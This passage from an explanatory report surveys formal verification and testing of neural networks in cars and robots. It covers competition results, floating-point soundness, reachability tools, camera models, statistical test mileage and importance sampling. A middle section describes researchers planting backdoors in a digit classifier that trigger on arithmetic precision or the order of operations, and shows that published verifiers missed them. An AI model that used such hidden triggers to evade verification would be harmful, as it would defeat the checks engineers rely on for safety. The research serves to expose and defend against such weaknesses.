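The networks for aircraft parts, from Collins Aerospace, are the closest to an industrial use. They estimate how long a mechanical component will last from in-flight sensor readings. Some of the properties specify how the estimate must change when a reading shifts in a given direction. Engineers can state these properties without referring to pixels. Seven tools settled every instance.

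Results were much worse for networks that classify road signs. These networks use weights of +1 or −1 to save computation, and the best of them recognises 96% of German test signs. No tool proved robustness around any of the chosen images, even for the smallest perturbation, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 instances. The benchmark uses too few images per network to show how common such weaknesses are, but it does show that a network can be highly accurate even when no tool proves it robust around any tested image.

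Branch and bound accounts for much of the leading tools' success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation, but never splits the problem into smaller cases. It settled 1,551 regular instances, fewer than half as many as α,β-CROWN, and proved 54 properties on ACAS Xu, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference.

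Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include six such networks. One classifies 83.5% of test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66.0% of its answers correct and robust to brightness changes of 2 steps out of 255 in every colour value. A network with the same architecture, trained for changes of 8 steps, reaches only 57.2% accuracy, with proofs for 35.5%. Even for these six networks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 cases unresolved with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

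### Comparison with networks in vehicles and robots

VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters. Carmakers seldom publish the size of their networks, but sizes are available for some robotics models. VNN-COMP's website cites vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements, as one reason verification matters. OpenVLA, an openly available model of this type from 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG16.

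Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16 but left 77 of 200 unresolved for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers contain operations such as products and exponentials, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. The transformer benchmark uses networks already simplified to two or three layers, and it excludes images that a basic method could verify. Difficulty also depends on the size of the region X. Some VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, and another benchmark, for indoor robots, considers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

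The closest match to the running example's camera network is a simplified version of YOLO, an object detector. The benchmark replaces YOLO's main part with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels, far smaller than those from a car's camera. The property requires the network to keep detecting an object when the image changes slightly. α,β-CROWN proved it in 66 of 72 instances. The result is encouraging for the method, but it does not bound the error in an estimated distance.

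Another benchmark does address distance. It joins two trained networks, one that generates camera images of a vehicle at a given distance ahead and one that estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks whether the estimate always stays close to the input distance. The combined network has only five inputs, the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, so the verifier doesn't need a definition of a car in pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. However, a proof covers only the images the generator can produce.

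### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers, like other programs, contain mistakes. To expose them, the α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark of false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 properties in the 2025 version, but CORA wrongly declared 18 of them true, and NeuralSAT 12. CORA also proved the cruise-control rule. That proof used CORA's separate analysis of control loops, so these errors do not refute it, but they are a good reason to check the proof with a second tool. On the 2026 version, which mixes true and false properties, CORA made no errors, NeuralSAT made eight and α,β-CROWN made one.

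The scoring can detect that a tool has wrongly declared a property true only if another tool produces a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT declared all 200 properties true and won, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

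A better safeguard would be for the verifier to output a proof that a small, independent program can check. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker, so it would matter much less whether a person or an AI system had written the verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require them.

### From real numbers to the deployed program

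Even a correct proof may not apply to the software in the car. Verifiers aim to bound the output of f as a function of real numbers, but a computer uses floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, and rounds after each operation. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the file format in which verifiers receive networks, has no formal definition of what its operations compute. The documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most vision networks, in one sentence. Two programs could therefore read the same file and compute different functions. A working group is preparing a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

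Rounding makes results depend on precision. In 32-bit arithmetic,

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

because the format has no room for 16,777,217 and rounds it down. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. The order of operations matters too. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may combine them in a different order on each run, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

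Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the real-number output, while a practically sound one bounds every output that the deployed program can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness. One example is the sum of 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³. If the ones are added first, every step is exact and the result is 512, so a verifier that uses interval arithmetic in this order reports a range from 512 to 512. A program that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones before subtracting 2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and outputs 0, which is outside that range.

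They used such sums to build backdoors into a small network that recognises handwritten digits, planting neurons that switch on a hidden behaviour when the sum comes out differently from normal. The trigger is the computing environment, not the image. The network with a precision backdoor classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

Szász and colleagues then tested the networks with eight published verifiers, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, whose methods are part of α,β-CROWN. All eight missed the precision backdoor and the hardest to detect of three backdoors based on the order of operations. All eight detected the easiest of the three, and half detected the middle one, which Szász and colleagues attributed to luck.

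The networks in these tests are highly artificial, because someone designed their weights to deceive and knew which computer the network would run on. The hardest order backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. In a normally trained network, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, which matters when the output is already close to the edge of the safe set. The main concern is therefore security. A carmaker that buys a trained network cannot rule out a backdoor with a proof about the network's real-number version, and the precision attack requires nothing more unusual than verifying at 64 bits and deploying at 32.

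Small discrepancies occur even without an attacker. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, the organisers set a reference environment and adopted a compromise. A counterexample whose output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but does not count against another tool's proof.

The compromise seems to have mattered for a cruise-control benchmark in the secondary track. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so the organisers accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least one instance. An engineer could avoid such borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter property, for example that the command is at most −0.01 m/s² rather than zero, if the margin exceeds any possible rounding error.

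Szász and colleagues describe conditions under which a practically sound verifier is feasible, though they do not offer one. If the deployed program always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can propagate bounds in that order, with the same precision and rounding. This consistency is easier to arrange on a small embedded processor than on a graphics processor. However, the proof holds only for that configuration, so a new compiler or chip may invalidate it.

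They name fixed-point arithmetic as the alternative. It stores numbers as integers with a fixed scale, such as thousandths. Adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as the total stays within range, and engineers can bound the rounding error elsewhere. The conversion changes the network's weights slightly, so the verifier has to check the converted network rather than the original.

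## Proving properties of the whole control loop

CORA's proof of the cruise-control rule covers 5 s of driving. In that time the network issues 50 commands, and each one changes the gap and speeds that the network receives next. Reachability analysis covers the whole sequence by computing the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from given starting states within a given time.

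### Reachability analysis step by step

Without its camera, the running example has six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The analysis starts from the set of all allowed starting states and repeats four operations for each control period of 0.1 s:

1. Bound the network's output over the current set, which gives a range of possible commands.
2. Push the set through the equations of motion for 0.1 s, allowing every command in that range.
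3. Enclose the result in a shape that a computer can store.
4. Check that no state in the enclosure breaks the gap rule.

If the check succeeds for all 50 periods, the rule holds from every starting state. If an enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states the cars can never reach.

Each enclosure is at least as large as the true set, and the next step starts from the enclosure, so the excess accumulates. One cause is that the analysis does not keep track of which command belongs to which state. For example, a controller might halve an error x at every step by adding −0.5x to it. An error between −1 and 1 then shrinks to within ±0.001 after ten steps. If the analysis bounds the command separately, the command ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and adding this to the range of x gives a new error between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the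 computed range is ±58. Tools avoid this by expressing the command as a function of the state, for instance with the linear bounds described in the previous section.

The choice of shape is another cause. If a square turns by an angle θ and the analysis encloses it in a new upright box, the width grows by a factor of

|cos θ| + |sin θ|

which is √2 for 45 degrees. Ten such steps widen the box 32-fold, although the square itself never changes size. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) illustrates it with equations that also describe a mass on a spring, whose position and speed trace a circle when plotted against each other. After eight turns of 45 degrees, a square 0.1 wide is back where it started, but its enclosure is 1.6 wide. Shorter steps make things worse, since a full revolution in steps of one degree widens the box about 480-fold.

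### Zonotopes, Taylor models and splitting

Zonotopes, which the previous section introduced for bounding networks, can turn with the set. A zonotope consists of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₕgₕ, with every β between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the vectors g are called generators. A square has two generators. To rotate it, the tool rotates the centre and both generators, and the result is exact.

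Nonlinear equations need an extra step, which *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) describes in simplified form. The tool replaces the equations with a linear approximation near the current set, applies it to the zonotope and adds a second zonotope large enough to contain the approximation error. Adding zonotopes means joining their lists of generators, so the list grows at every step and the tool must shorten it. It can enclose the surplus generators in an upright box, which brings back some of the wrapping effect, or stretch the remaining generators until they cover the surplus. RAZeR estimates which option will loosen the set less at the next step and chooses separately for each generator. On eleven nonlinear test problems, it gave tighter sets in almost all cases and took about 10% more computing time on average.

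Zonotopes have flat sides, so they can't exactly represent the curved sets that nonlinear motion can produce. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and stays constant while y grows from zero at the rate x². After one second, the states form the curve y = x², which has no area, but the smallest axis-aligned box around it has an area of 2. Polynomial zonotopes, which CORA uses, also allow powers and products of the β values, so they can represent this curve exactly.

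Taylor models, used by JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach, express the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the remaining error. This preserves the dependence on the starting state, but it works best on narrow sets. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. Its Taylor series around zero is 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …, and at x = 1 each term is 25 times as large as the one before. With polynomials of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial, which is fitted to the whole interval rather than to its midpoint, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Similar functions occur in controllers that blend smoothly between modes, where a sharper transition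 narrows the set a Taylor polynomial can handle.

With any of these shapes, the tool can reduce the approximation error by splitting the starting states into smaller sets and analysing each separately. The number of sets rises quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten pieces gives 100 sets for two variables and a trillion for twelve.

### The 2026 competition on neural network control

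Four tools participated in the ARCH-COMP category on neural network control in 2026, which used the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. The table gives the verdicts and times in seconds that Sasaki and colleagues report. A dash means they report no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 | proved, 0.1 |
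| Cart with rotating weight, 3 controllers | 4 | proved, 2.4–9.0 | proved, 2.9–7.1 | proved, 0.1–66 | 2 proved, 0.04 each |
| Simple steered car | 4 | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | proved, 7.1 | – |
| Aircraft collision advice, 8 cases | 4 | 3 proved, 5 refuted, under 0.3 each | 3 proved, 5 refuted, under 0.4 each | 2 proved, 2 refuted, under 0.1 each | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 | refuted, 0.03 |
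| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | unsettled | proved, 67 | proved, 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | refuted, 5.6 | refuted, 1.2 | refuted, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | 12 | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | refuted, 1.9 | – |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 7.2 | unclear, 0.9 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | unsettled | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unsettled | – | unsettled | – |
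| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | unsettled | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 | proved, 33 |
| Cart-pole balancing | 4 | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 | unsettled | – | – |

All four tools proved the cruise-control rule, so the result no longer depends on CORA alone. immrax solves a slightly different problem, in which the network reacts continuously instead of every 0.1 s. One entry is "unclear" because the competition report lists the property as refuted in its table but as verified by immrax in its text.

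The verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach cut its time on the first double-pendulum controller from 40 minutes to 14. Nobody settled the docking benchmark, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. In CORA's analysis, the enclosures grew uncontrollably even though the simulated runs looked stable. Cart-pole balancing is hard because its controller acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, so error can accumulate over 500 steps.

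The navigation results show that training affects how hard a controller is to verify. Both controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained one on sets of states and the other on single points. CORA took 2.3 s on the set-trained controller and 412 s on the point-trained one. CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 25 sets for the set-trained controller and 640 for the point-trained one.

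These problems are small. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and no plant has more than 12 state variables. The starting sets are often small too. In the attitude benchmark, each variable starts within a range of only 0.01. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only after shrinking the starting range of each uncertain variable to a hundredth of its original size.

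*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applied branch and bound to the whole loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, joins the network and the equations of motion for all time steps into one graph. When a bound is too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron or the range of a state variable at any time step. With the same number of subproblems, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

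They tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of 12 instances from the 2025 suite, in which the state jumps from one step to the next instead of following a continuous curve. CLIPPER handled ten, proving six properties and computing reachable sets for four systems whose specified properties do not hold. CORA handled eight and immrax seven. CLIPPER took 0.5 s on cruise control, compared with 60 s for CORA. It was slower than CORA on the steered car and the navigation problems, probably because it stores its sets as axis-aligned boxes and these systems rotate them. No tool solved the discrete-time quadrotor or docking problems. The competition's quadrotor proofs are for the continuous-time system, so the quadrotor result does not contradict them.

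### What the camera adds

With a camera, one step of the loop becomes

next state = plant(state, controller(camera(state, surroundings)))

A proof must cover every image the camera could produce from any state in the current set, in all the light, weather and traffic that the operational design domain allows. Nobody has equations for the road's appearance like those physics provides for the car's motion.

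A learned image generator can replace the camera, as in the distance benchmark of the previous section. Besides the state, it receives a few extra numbers that represent everything else that affects the image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a common type of generator, these numbers are random noise with no physical meaning. An engineer therefore cannot tell from a proof for all noise values between −0.8 and 0.8 whether it covers fog.

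Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, designed a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, with stated ranges. They also improved the verification method and tested it on a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. The state has only two variables, distance (up to 60 m) and speed (up to 30 m/s), and they divided this state space into 10,000 cells. Using an existing GAN that produces 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The new analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours, or 43 days on one high-end graphics processor.

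Most of the failures reveal little about the networks, because no controller could have prevented them. At full braking, the simulated car decelerates at 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. In just under a third of the range of distances and speeds, it is already too close to avoid a collision. The proofs for the remaining cells are more informative, but Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that the generator matches the camera it replaces. They also trained their own generators on images from a driving simulator rather than a real camera.

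Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the extra inputs, so each physical state produces exactly one image. Across four simulated systems, the bounds on how well each system met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. The method assumes that nothing except the modelled state changes the image, so a proof for the car at 50 m from the obstacle covers only one view of the obstacle at that distance, in one kind of light.

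The generator was also trained to make the controller respond as it would to the original image. This improves the match in the controller's responses, but it ties the generator to one controller. In the braking example, runs with the generator still differed from runs with the simulated camera by an average of 4.45% of the range of the state variables, and the proof does not account for that difference.

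Another approach leaves images out of the proof and assumes a bound on the perception error, as in the camera requirement derived earlier. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, combine this assumption with a different way of computing reachable sets. They begin with a function l(x) that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failure states. For an aircraft on a runway that extends 10 m to either side of the centreline, l could be 10 m minus the distance from the centreline. The method then works backwards from the end of the run. In discrete form, it computes

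V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V(x′, t + Δt) over all allowed errors e

where x′ is the next state when the controller acts on the estimate x + e. If V is positive at the start, no sequence of allowed errors can cause a failure.

This calculation works on a grid of states, so it does not have to approximate the reachable set with a box or zonotope. On a small simulated rover, Lin and colleagues computed an unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times smaller than the one from a tool that propagates sets. The method scales poorly because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their grid has 101 points for each of three variables, about a million in total, and the quadrotor's 12 variables would need about 10²⁴. The solver also approximates the values numerically, so a strict proof requires a bound on the numerical error.

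For an aircraft that taxis by camera, the error bounds came from simulated runway images. The controller was safe over 20 s for bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors, but not for bounds that covered 99.7%. About 0.3% of the errors in the test data were therefore larger than the proof's bounds. The guarantee no longer applies once an error exceeds the bound, although one such error may not necessarily take the aircraft off the runway, since the analysis assumes the worst allowed error at every moment.

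Developers who use an image generator have to show that its images include everything relevant that the real camera could see, while those who use an error bound have to show that the perception network stays within the bound throughout the operational design domain. The error bound is easier to check against recorded drives with accurate distance measurements, and it works with a perception network of any size. The generator keeps more detail because it can reproduce how errors depend on the scene.

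### The plant model and the real plant

Even without a camera, a proof applies only to the equations given to the tool. In the single-pendulum benchmark, for example, three tools proved that the trained network brings the pendulum into the required range within 0.5 s and keeps it there until 1 s, if the computer holds each command for 0.05 s. immrax models the network as reacting continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails. According to Akinwande and colleagues, it also fails in the discrete-time version. All these results can be correct because they are about different models of the same pendulum.

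The usual discrete-time version assumes that the rate of change at the start of a step stays constant throughout the step. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² from 30 m/s travels 125 m in 5 s, but the discrete version with steps of 0.1 s travels 125.5 m. Half a metre rarely matters when the margin is 20 m, but it can reverse the verdict when the margin is small. Xie and Alanwar, whose proofs are also about discrete-time models, describe how to correct for this by bounding the difference between the discrete step and the continuous motion and adding that bound to the set at every step.

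Bounding the difference between the equations and a real machine is harder. The cruise-control benchmark has no hills, worn brakes or heavy loads. The airplane benchmark simplifies much more, setting the mass, gravitational acceleration and main moments of inertia all to 1.

Suppose a loaded follower decelerates 0.5 m/s² less than its model predicts. If the controller does not compensate, after 5 s the car is 2.5 m/s faster and 6.25 m further forward than predicted. The higher speed also lengthens the required gap by 3.5 m, so the margin is 9.75 m smaller than in the proof.

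Engineers can allow for this by adding an unknown disturbance w to the follower's acceleration and repeating the proof for every w between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s². The steered-car benchmark already includes such a disturbance, but only of 0.0001. A wider range for w covers more real cars but makes the enclosures grow faster, and if the range is too wide, the tool can no longer prove the rule. The range has to come from measurements on real cars, so the proof depends on the accuracy of those measurements.

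### Large models in the loop

End-to-end driving networks turn camera images directly into driving commands. Like the vision-language-action models that control robots, they put a large network at the centre of the control loop, and verification tools are far from handling such a loop as a whole. In the emergency-braking study, Akinwande and colleagues verified only 10 of the 10,000 cells in ten GPU-hours with their largest perception network, which has 1.73 million parameters. OpenVLA, the robot model from the previous section, is about 4,000 times as large.

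Faster tools would not remove the other obstacles. An end-to-end network might not contain any distance estimate that engineers could bound, so the proof would need a model of the images instead. For a household robot, that model would have to cover every room the robot might enter. Someone would also have to define what counts as a correct response to every instruction a person might give.

Zheng and colleagues therefore argue for keeping foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind such systems, outside the trusted core (the parts on which the safety argument depends). In their design, these models help interpret scenes and propose plans but do not directly control the machine. They concentrate verification on parts with a precise definition of correctness, such as contracts between components, data conversion, and small networks.

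The running example shows why this makes a proof possible. Suppose a large driving network proposes an acceleration, and a short program accepts it only if the gap will remain long enough for the car to cancel its closing speed. Otherwise the program brakes. A proof about this program can treat the proposal as completely arbitrary. It then covers a network of any size and remains valid after retraining. (A later section describes fallback controllers in detail.)

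This protection limits what the system can do. A driver may safely move into a short gap because the driver behind has slowed and waved them in. A large network might learn to recognise this, but the program would reject the manoeuvre because its rule uses only distances and speeds.

The emergency-braking study also suggests, on a small scale, that developers who insist on a proof may have to accept worse perception. The 1.73-million-parameter perception network misjudged distances by 0.17 m on average, compared with 0.38 m for a simpler network with 98,000 parameters. Within the same computing limit, however, the researchers completed proofs for 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the more accurate one.

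If the program gets its distances and speeds from the large network, that network is back in the trusted core. A separate radar or a smaller camera network avoids this, but it needs its own evidence. The proof also covers only the rule in the program. The car could keep a safe distance and still drive through a red light, so developers have to rely on testing for everything the rule leaves out.

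## Testing and statistical evidence before release

Proofs do not cover most of a car's behaviour, so developers rely on testing for the rest. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) distinguish the risk a system poses in a single scenario from its average risk to society, such as the number of fatal accidents per mile. Developers study the risk in a single scenario by staging particular situations, and the average risk by driving long distances.

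### Scenario-based testing

A scenario is a short episode of traffic described by parameters. In the running example it might be "the car ahead brakes", with parameters for the speeds, the starting gap, the braking force and the lighting. Fixing every parameter gives engineers a test they can run in simulation or on a track and repeat after each software change. Grouping the results by driving competency shows where a car is weak. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) does this with competencies such as responding to a traffic light or to a stopped vehicle that blocks part of the lane.

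The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, engineers look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and test the hazardous scenarios they have identified. They must also show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. The standard recommends exploring real roads and long-term fleet testing for this, because a list of scenarios contains only what somebody has thought of or recorded.

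### Searching for failures

Falsification is an automated search for a run that breaks a formal requirement. The search program picks parameters, simulates the run, calculates its robustness value ρ, and uses ρ to choose the next parameters. For the gap rule, ρ is the smallest margin in metres during the run.

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, 55 m apart, which is 3 m more than the rule requires. The lead car brakes at b m/s². The follower notices only after a delay of τ seconds, perhaps because the camera network missed several images, and then brakes equally hard. For delays up to 1.4 s, the margin is smallest just before the follower brakes:

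ρ = 3 − ½bτ²

The first test, with b = 2 and τ = 0.5, gives 2.75 m. Raising b to 4 gives 2.5 m, and then raising τ to 1 gives 1 m. The fourth test raises b to 8 and gives −1 m, which breaks the rule. If the program drew b at random between 0 and 8 and τ between 0 and 1, only 1.8% of its tests would break the rule, so it would need 56 tests on average to find a violation. A pass/fail score would not have guided the search, because the first three tests all passed.

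A real simulator has no such formula, so the program has to treat it as a black box and use general optimisation methods, which can get stuck where every small change raises ρ. Cameras make the search harder because a network may detect the car ahead at every light level down to some threshold and then lose it completely. ρ does not change until the light reaches that threshold, so the search has no slope to follow. Engineers can create a slope by also scoring something that changes earlier, such as the network's confidence.

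A violation is a definite result about the simulated car, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Falsification also does not account for how often a scenario occurs. A lead car braking at 8 m/s² during a one-second camera lapse, for example, may be very rare. The search is also as likely to find a bug in the simulator as a defect in the car, because both lower ρ.

### Coverage

Coverage measures are meant to show how much a set of tests has left untried. Structural coverage is uninformative for a neural network, so researchers proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. They reasoned that a neuron no test has activated may cause behaviour nobody has seen.

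High neuron coverage is easy to reach. The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), used earlier to illustrate verification, has two neurons, and a single test at x = 1 activates both, giving 100% coverage. Coverage also does not depend on the order of the images, so it cannot distinguish a run of misses from the same number of scattered ones. The controller and the brakes do not affect it either. Zheng and colleagues report that participants in the March 2026 seminar considered neural coverage, like model accuracy and input diversity, limited evidence about the safety of a system.

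Coverage of driving conditions is a more relevant measure. Ten conditions with five values each give 9.8 million combinations, too many to test on a track. Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from different conditions appears in at least one test, which takes at least 25 tests and in practice a few dozen. It will find a failure that occurs whenever low sun and a white trailer coincide, but it may miss one that also requires a wet road. If nobody listed trailers as a condition, full coverage of the list provides no evidence about how the system handles them.

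### The 3/p rule

Long-distance driving does not depend on a list. Suppose failures occur independently at an average rate of p per mile. The number of failures in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none is

P(no failure in n miles) = e^(−pn)

A system whose true rate is p or higher has at most this probability of completing n miles without a failure. Setting it to 5% gives

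n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a system causes at most one death per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a death. The confidence level means that a system with a higher death rate would pass at most one time in twenty, not that a system that passes has a 95% probability of being safe. If one death occurs, showing the same bound takes 474 million miles, and if two occur, it takes 630 million.

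The rule is practical for more frequent failures. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from ISO 21448 in which an emergency braking system sometimes brakes for no reason. Under the standard's criterion, this must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If people averaged one such collision every 2 million miles, the developer would need about 6 million miles without false braking. The criterion is strict because most false braking causes no collision.

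Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the US research institute RAND, made the calculation well known in *Driving to Safety*. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an engineering news article, they started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that 275 million miles of test driving would be needed. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. The argument was not new. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, complains that RAND's work does not mention Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini, who preceded it in aerospace by almost 25 years.

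The death rate for human drivers has stayed at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Showing that an automated fleet is modestly safer than human drivers takes much more driving than showing that it is as safe. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for an improvement of 20%. Over that distance, at the lower rate of 1.1, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44. A count of 44 has a standard deviation of about 6.6 from chance alone, so the difference of 11 is only just large enough for 95% confidence.

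No developer drives that far before release. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that cars whose drivers may look away need about as much test driving as today's cars with supervised assistance. The derivation that works for supervised systems would give an infeasible target for these cars. Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed the published ways to reduce the mileage and found that each had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

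### Importance sampling

One way to need fewer runs is to test dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. If r(x) is the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the tests, the estimated probability of failure after n tests is

(1/n) × the sum over all failed runs of r(x)/q(x)

A scenario that appears in the tests a thousand times more often than in real operation therefore gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero wherever failures can happen.

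Suppose that in one of every 10,000 episodes of following another car, the lead car brakes hard while the sun dazzles the camera, and that the follower then fails 5% of the time. Suppose also that it never fails otherwise. The true failure probability is 5 in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 20 million episodes to produce 100 failures, enough for a standard error of 10%. Now let half the tests be dazzling ones. Each failure has the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 4,000 tests, about 2,000 are dazzling and 100 fail, so the estimate is

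100 × 0.0002 / 4,000 = 0.000005

which is correct, has the same standard error and took one five-thousandth of the runs.

The method fails if r(x) is wrong. If the dazzling episodes actually occur once in 1,000, as they might on an east–west road in winter, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate. The 4,000 tests would not reveal this, and the calculated error would still be 10%.

The method also fails when engineers concentrate the tests on the wrong conditions. Suppose the follower also fails in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary episodes, for an unknown reason. These failures are twice as common in real traffic as those caused by dazzling, but the 2,000 ordinary tests have a 98% chance of showing none, in which case the estimate misses two thirds of the risk. If one does occur, it has a weight of 2 and multiplies the estimate by about a hundred. More runs will not help if the simulator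 cannot produce the scenario, for example because it has no overturned trucks.

### When simulation and reality differ

How closely a simulator must match the world depends on the claim being tested. For the gap rule, it must reproduce the brakes, the road's grip, the software's timing, the camera network's errors and the way other people drive. Small omissions can reverse a test result. In the falsification example, a simulated follower with a delay of 0.8 s keeps a margin of 0.44 m when the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². If the simulator omits the 0.2 s that real brakes need to build up pressure, the actual margin is −1 m.

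Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, describe a hypothetical robot that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact in reality. The simulation had idealised how the gripper yields under load and had run the controller on a perfectly regular clock. They argue that gripper contact and controller timing each need their own evidence, from measurements of contact forces and of the control loop's timing. Under their "weakest-link" rule, a claim about the deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on, so realistic graphics would not make up for a lack of measurements of the brakes.

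Engineers measure how well a simulator matches reality by running the same test in both. They can brake a real car and its simulated copy from the same speed and compare the stopping distances. For the camera, they can recreate a recorded drive in simulation and compare the network's distance errors on the real and simulated images. Comparing pixels would be less useful, because a network may ignore large differences in brightness and react to a faint texture that no person would notice. For the simulator as a whole, they can repeat a sample of simulated scenarios on a track and count how often the two verdicts agree.

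The worst disagreement is a test that passes in simulation but fails on the track. The 3/p rule applies to these too, with tests in place of miles. If 30 tests chosen at random from those that passed in simulation also pass on the track, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of simulated passes would fail there. That bound is useful for finding design errors but far too weak to support a claim about one death in 100 million miles.

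A physical testbed exposed such a disagreement in the space-debris robot arm project mentioned earlier. A carmaker can build a testbed for brakes, but not one that reproduces the behaviour of other road users.

### Robotaxi crash rates

Driverless taxis have now covered distances that seemed out of reach in 2016, but they drove most of those miles after release. Waymo, the largest US operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities.

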